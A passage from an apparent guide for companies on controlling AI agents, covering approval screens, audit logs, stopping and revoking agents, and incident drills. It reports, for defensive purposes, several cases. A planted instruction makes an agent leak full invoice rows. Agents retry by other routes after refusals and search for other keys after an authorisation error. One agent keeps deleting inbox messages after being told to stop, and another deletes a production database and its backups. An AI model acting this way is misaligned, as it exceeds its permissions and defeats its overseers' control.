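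Suppliers responded quickly to OpenClaw's popularity. By late March 2026, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Nvidia had released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw safer, and Perplexity had announced a business version of its own agent. Anthropic had added a feature to Claude Cowork that lets people start tasks from a phone while the agent runs on their computer. A company that buys such a product still has to secure the employee's laptop if the agent runs there with the employee's permissions.

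OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger isolation, roles, approval rules, better handling of passwords and keys, and audit records. Browser users with limited access must ask another administrator to approve extra privileges. Franzen judges that OpenClaw can now address many of the earlier security concerns, "but not necessarily by default".

A company that adopts OpenClaw still has to decide who shares an installation. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each copy of the central program serves one trusted operator or a group whose members trust each other. Employees with different permissions should therefore have separate copies with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines. The named roles don't replace this separation, since the documentation describes them as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

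OpenClaw Enterprise is a separate project intended to provide that isolation. OpenAI started it and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia are helping to develop it. Lin (2026) announced it on 29 September in *OpenClaw Enterprise* as free software that organisations run on their own infrastructure. It is meant to provide firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions and central records. At the time, it was suitable for internal pilots, which Red Hat and OpenAI were already running, and version 1.0 was planned for later in the year.

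Lin also writes that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default. The claim is an impression from conversations with organisations, not a count, and comes from a project that offers an alternative. Until version 1.0 is out and the company has tested it, OpenClaw Enterprise is suitable only for a pilot with data that the company could tolerate losing.

Approved agents cause incidents too. Axios cites a Financial Times report that an agent at Amazon Web Services caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system after someone gave it the wrong permissions. Replacing an employee's agent with an approved one lets the company control its permissions, but the company still has to set them correctly.

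### A decision procedure

1. **Deal with urgent dangers first.** Disconnect an agent if it is an outdated version, has skills that nobody has reviewed or can be reached from the public internet. Withdraw its access to work accounts, then replace the passwords and keys it could read. Uninstalling it is not enough, because copies of those keys may exist elsewhere.
2. **Establish where it runs and how it connects.** Find out who owns the machine, which accounts the agent uses, and whether it has app permission, a password or a browser session.
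3. **Limit the accounts.** Cancel app permissions that nobody has approved and remove data that the employee doesn't need. Do this even if the company plans to block the agent, because account limits will still apply if it moves to another machine.
4. **Block it where the company manages the machine.** Use a block that the employee can't undo, and test it with a variant. On a personal laptop, refuse access to sensitive systems instead.
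5. **Ask what work the agent did.** If the company has an approved agent for that work, move the employee to it. If not, decide whether the work justifies a pilot on a separate machine, with its own accounts, invented or harmless data, a named owner and an end date.
6. **Write the rule.** Cover devices and accounts, and describe what the software does instead of listing products. Tell employees how to request an agent and how long an answer will take.
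7. **Check the result after 60 days.** Repeat the search for agents, count requests and exceptions, and ask employees which tasks still have no approved tool. A fall in the number of agents on laptops is good news only if connected apps and mail forwarding haven't risen.

At the retailer, the procedure leads to different decisions for three employees who all use an agent to sort supplier mail. The first runs OpenClaw on an enrolled Windows laptop, so the retailer blocks it there and moves the employee to the shared assistant. The second runs it on a private Mac with app permission for the work mailbox. The retailer cancels that permission and stops the Mac from signing in to work mail, but leaves the computer alone. The third uses a hosted agent that sorts mail at night, which the shared assistant can't yet do. The retailer disconnects the agent and sets up a 60-day pilot with a separate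 mailbox that receives only copies of routine delivery notices.

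## Approving, recording and stopping agent actions

Somebody has to approve an agent's riskier actions, record what it does and stop it when something goes wrong. Who can do this depends on the deployment.

| Task | External service agent | Shared internal platform | Employee-installed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | Company staff, since a dishonest customer would confirm anything | The employee who asked, or a second employee for larger effects | The employee, unless a company system requires a second person |
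| Record it | The company, or the supplier that hosts the agent | The company, or the supplier that hosts the agent | The company for its own systems only |
| Stop the agent | The company or the hosting supplier | The company or the hosting supplier | The employee or the hosting service; the company only on a managed laptop |
| Revoke its access | The company | The company | The company for work accounts, the employee for private ones |

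If a supplier hosts the agent, the contract should state who can stop it at night and how quickly.

### Which actions need a person

OpenAI treats three kinds of action as consequential: changes to production systems (the ones that real customers depend on), movements of sensitive data, and significant payments or other external actions. A company can sort an agent's actions like this:

1. **Forbid what must never happen.** A rule in the mail system can block payroll files from leaving the company. No approval in a chat window should override it.
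2. **Allow what belongs to the task and is easy to reverse**, such as saving a draft, and record it.
3. **Ask a person about the rest**, especially when the decision needs knowledge that fixed rules lack. Signing a new contract is an example.
4. **Limit each approval** to one action and a short time.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

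An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

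That check, called auto mode, uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) to review actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943.

The classifier did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions, all of which went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure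 themselves.

Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

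*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

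### What the approver needs to see

An agent's request for approval can look harmless and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

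Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge six harmless and six unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
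| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's additional benefit is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than an employee would normally see, so reviewers at work may be less alert.

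The screen with the summary followed four rules that a company can copy:

1. Quote the user's original restriction.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's records and not from the agent's description.
3. State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the screen would explain that the attachment contains full invoice rows.
4. Link each claim to the record behind it, and mark any gaps in the evidence.

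*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing the approver whether the action can be reversed. If the agent has read text from outside, the approver should see all of it, because hidden instructions made the project owner's consent ineffective in IBM's first test.

An agent may try another route after a user refuses its request. One practitioner in the same study refused several requests and then watched the agent do this. If an employee refuses a command that would transfer a file, for example, the company should therefore block any transfer of that file, not just that command. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

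### Whether fewer approvals work better

If people stop reading requests, one remedy is to send fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions.

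| How the group made decisions | Average number of requests | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The third group received far fewer requests than the first but also blocked fewer excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The second group received about as many requests as the third, including all seven that mattered, and blocked almost as many excessive actions as the first. Yan recruited some of the third group later, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

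These results are consistent with a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which concludes that reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. The simulation used an assumed, not measured, rate at which people tire of requests.

Well-placed checks can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people corrected an agent's mistakes. Checks at calculated points during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the study added checks and tested only ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show the effect of removing checks or how well they work against attacks.

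Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People therefore seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they approve or deny a single action, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

Reducing the number of requests helps only if approvers spend more time on each one and see better information. Even early in a session, about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Suppose the imaginary retailer's refund agent handles 90 requests on a busy day, four of them for more than £100. At 33 seconds each, a person would need about 50 minutes to approve all 90. Approving only the four large ones would take just over two minutes, which leaves time to check the warehouse record for each.

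A company can centrally set the approval mode in copies of Claude Code that it manages, but not in those that employees use through personal subscriptions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on personal plans, so an agent that the company hasn't approved may take most actions without asking even the employee. For these agents, the company has to build any approval step into its own systems, such as a payment system that requires a second person to approve.

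### The minimum record

After an incident, the company has to establish who asked for the work, which agent did it and what changed. The table shows an invented entry for the refund agent and what the company could record if an employee had installed the agent.

| Field | Refund agent's entry | Employee-installed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Customer 20418 | The employee's account, even if the agent acted unprompted |
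| Which agent and task | Refund agent, version 7, conversation 8812 | Usually nothing |
| Tool and destination | Refund tool, original card | Only requests to company systems |
| Decision | Allowed, below the £100 limit | Only decisions by company systems |
| Result | £64 paid, with a payment reference | Only changes in company systems |

OpenAI's minimum also includes any approvals, the policy that applied and a link to the company's other security records. The entry should show whether a control blocked the action or it took effect, because only actions that took effect need repair.

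A gateway can record the requested action and the permissions behind it, endpoint monitoring can show the state of the machine, and the harness can record the task and the steps that led to the request. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. But on an employee's laptop, the employee or the agent may be able to change the harness's log, so the company should send logs to a separate store that the agent cannot edit. For unapproved agents, the company should rely on the records of the systems they contact.

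### Why IBM's testers went unnoticed

Ordinary security monitoring may not flag an agent's activity even when it records it. When Eykholt and colleagues tested the GitHub assistant, the monitoring that already protected other applications in the same cloud raised no alarm because the requests came from a trusted internal service.

The systems also did not always log the agents' own steps. Ordinary logs could show that a program had opened a file, but not which instruction had led the agent to open it. Collecting these steps is harder in large systems, where one task may run across several machines and services.

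Alerts should therefore compare an agent's actions with its task, wherever the requests come from. The retailer could set an alert to trigger when its refund agent contacts an unfamiliar server or opens 500 customers' orders in an hour. An alert only reports the problem, so the limits in the tools still have to prevent the damage.

Incomplete records make automatic detection much weaker. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that follows data from one step to the next. It detected 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps when records were complete, but only 63.8% when some were missing. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed to 76.7%.

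*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes similar gaps in practice. Workshop participants said that companies may not know who is using which systems on personal devices, and cannot see what outside applications do with their data. Some also said it was unclear what to do after monitoring found an anomaly. The company should therefore decide who will respond to an alert before switching it on.

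Detailed logs can also expose personal information. For most purposes, the retailer can record a document's reference number instead of its contents. If investigators sometimes need the full conversation, the retailer can store it separately, let fewer people read it and delete it after a short time.

### Why stopping an agent does not end its access

OpenAI points out that stopping a task and revoking its access are separate operations. Another program may still hold a valid token after the task ends, and the agent may continue with data it has already copied even after an administrator revokes the token.

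In this invented example, the retailer's shared assistant starts an export job on another server and gives the job a token that lasts 60 minutes. The job copies 20 documents a minute.

| Minute | What happens | Documents copied after the assistant stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant receives the token and starts the job | – |
| 5 | An administrator stops the assistant, but the job continues | 0 |
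| 12 | The administrator revokes the token | 140 |
| 60 | The token expires, if nobody has revoked it | 1,100 |

At minute 5, the token is valid for another 55 minutes. Revoking it at minute 12 helps only if the document store checks whether the issuer has revoked it. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they would accept it until minute 60. For those services, the company needs very short-lived tokens or a way to block the account directly.

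Now suppose the agent runs on an employee's personal laptop and uses a browser login that lasts 30 days. The employee closes the agent five minutes after logging in, but a script it created keeps using the login, which remains valid for almost 30 more days, about 785 times as long as the token did. If the employee can open 6,000 documents, the script can copy all of them in five hours at the same speed. The company can end the login session and block the account, but it cannot stop a script on that laptop or recover the copies.

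If a company revokes an agent's access but leaves it running, the agent may look for other credentials. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met an authorisation error and began searching settings files for other keys. Where the company controls the machine, it should stop the agent and revoke its access at the same time. If the agent runs on an employee's personal laptop, the company should revoke access immediately and ask the employee to stop the agent.

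A stop button has to end the agent's process from outside the model, because the agent may not obey a chat message asking it to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent had been told to confirm first but began deleting messages from a real inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

OpenAI divides the response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning. A company can put this into practice as follows:

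1. **Stop** the agent, any other agents or jobs it has started, and any schedule that would restart it.
2. **Contain** the incident by refusing new tokens, then revoking existing tokens and login sessions. If only one tool is unsafe, disable that tool and leave the others running.
3. **Check** the containment by trying the old credentials with a harmless request at every connected service.
4. **Recover** by using the record to find and repair each completed effect.
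5. **Learn** by correcting the control that failed and repeating the test before the agent resumes work.

Software can carry out steps the company has approved beforehand, such as disabling a tool after a set number of errors. People should decide ambiguous cases, because an unnecessary shutdown can also harm customers.

### What a company can undo

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

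PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said an AI coding agent deleted the company's data and backups with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane said the agent used a token that was created for managing web domains but allowed any operation, and that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data.

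Railway at first appeared unable to recover the data but later restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway also applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly.

Nobody could have noticed the deletion and stopped the agent within nine seconds. A token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule at Railway requiring a second person to approve deleting a production database. A delay before the deletion took effect would have made it reversible, and backups in a separate account would have survived.

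A delay is useful only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return. The company needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

| Effect | Can the company undo it? | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Yes, with a delay or a separate backup | A tested restoration |
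| Wrong entry in the accounts | Usually, with a correcting entry | A record of the old value |
| Payment | Sometimes, if the bank or recipient cooperates | A payment delay and an urgent contact at the bank |
| Signed contract | Only if the terms, the law or the other party allow it | Approval before signing |
| Exposed password or key | The company can replace it, but not undo what someone did with it | A list of where it works |
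| Data sent to an outsider | No, because copies may remain | Limits on reading and sending |

Approval is most valuable for actions the company can't reverse. For deletions, a delay and a good backup may protect the company better than another approval request that an employee accepts without reading.

### A drill for each deployment

OpenAI recommends practising the response to incidents, including a compromised tool or an agent trying to send out sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy. The time limits below are examples that a company should adjust to the harm its agent could do.

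**External service agent.** On a Saturday evening, a tester tells the person on call that the refund tool is compromised, while trial customers keep requesting refunds. The person on call has to disable refunds without taking down parcel tracking. The retailer passes if:

- no trial refund goes through more than five minutes after the call;
- customers see a fixed message and can still reach a person;
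- staff can list every refund from the past hour, including any that the agent had started but not finished;
- the agent resumes refunds only after its named owner agrees.

**Shared internal platform.** A trial employee's assistant starts a background job and tries to send an invented customer record to an outside test address. The response team has to end that employee's tasks while other employees continue working. If a supplier hosts the platform, its support staff take part. The retailer passes if:

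- the record doesn't leave the company, and the attempt raises an alert;
- the assistant and the background job both stop within ten minutes;
- every connected service refuses the old token after the team has revoked it;
- the log connects the employee, the agent, the attempted transfer and the refusal.

**Employee-installed agent.** A tester plays an employee who reports on a Friday night that an agent on a personal laptop is behaving strangely. The agent uses a browser login to a trial work account, and a hosted service also has permission to read the account's mail. The response team may not touch the laptop. The retailer passes if:

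- the trial account refuses both the browser login and the hosted service within 15 minutes;
- the employee receives clear instructions for stopping the agent, without a threat that would discourage future reports;
- signing in again requires a physical security key that the agent can't use alone;
- the team can list what the account opened, sent and changed, even if it can't tell which actions were the agent's;
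- the incident report treats every file the account downloaded as a copy that the company no longer controls.
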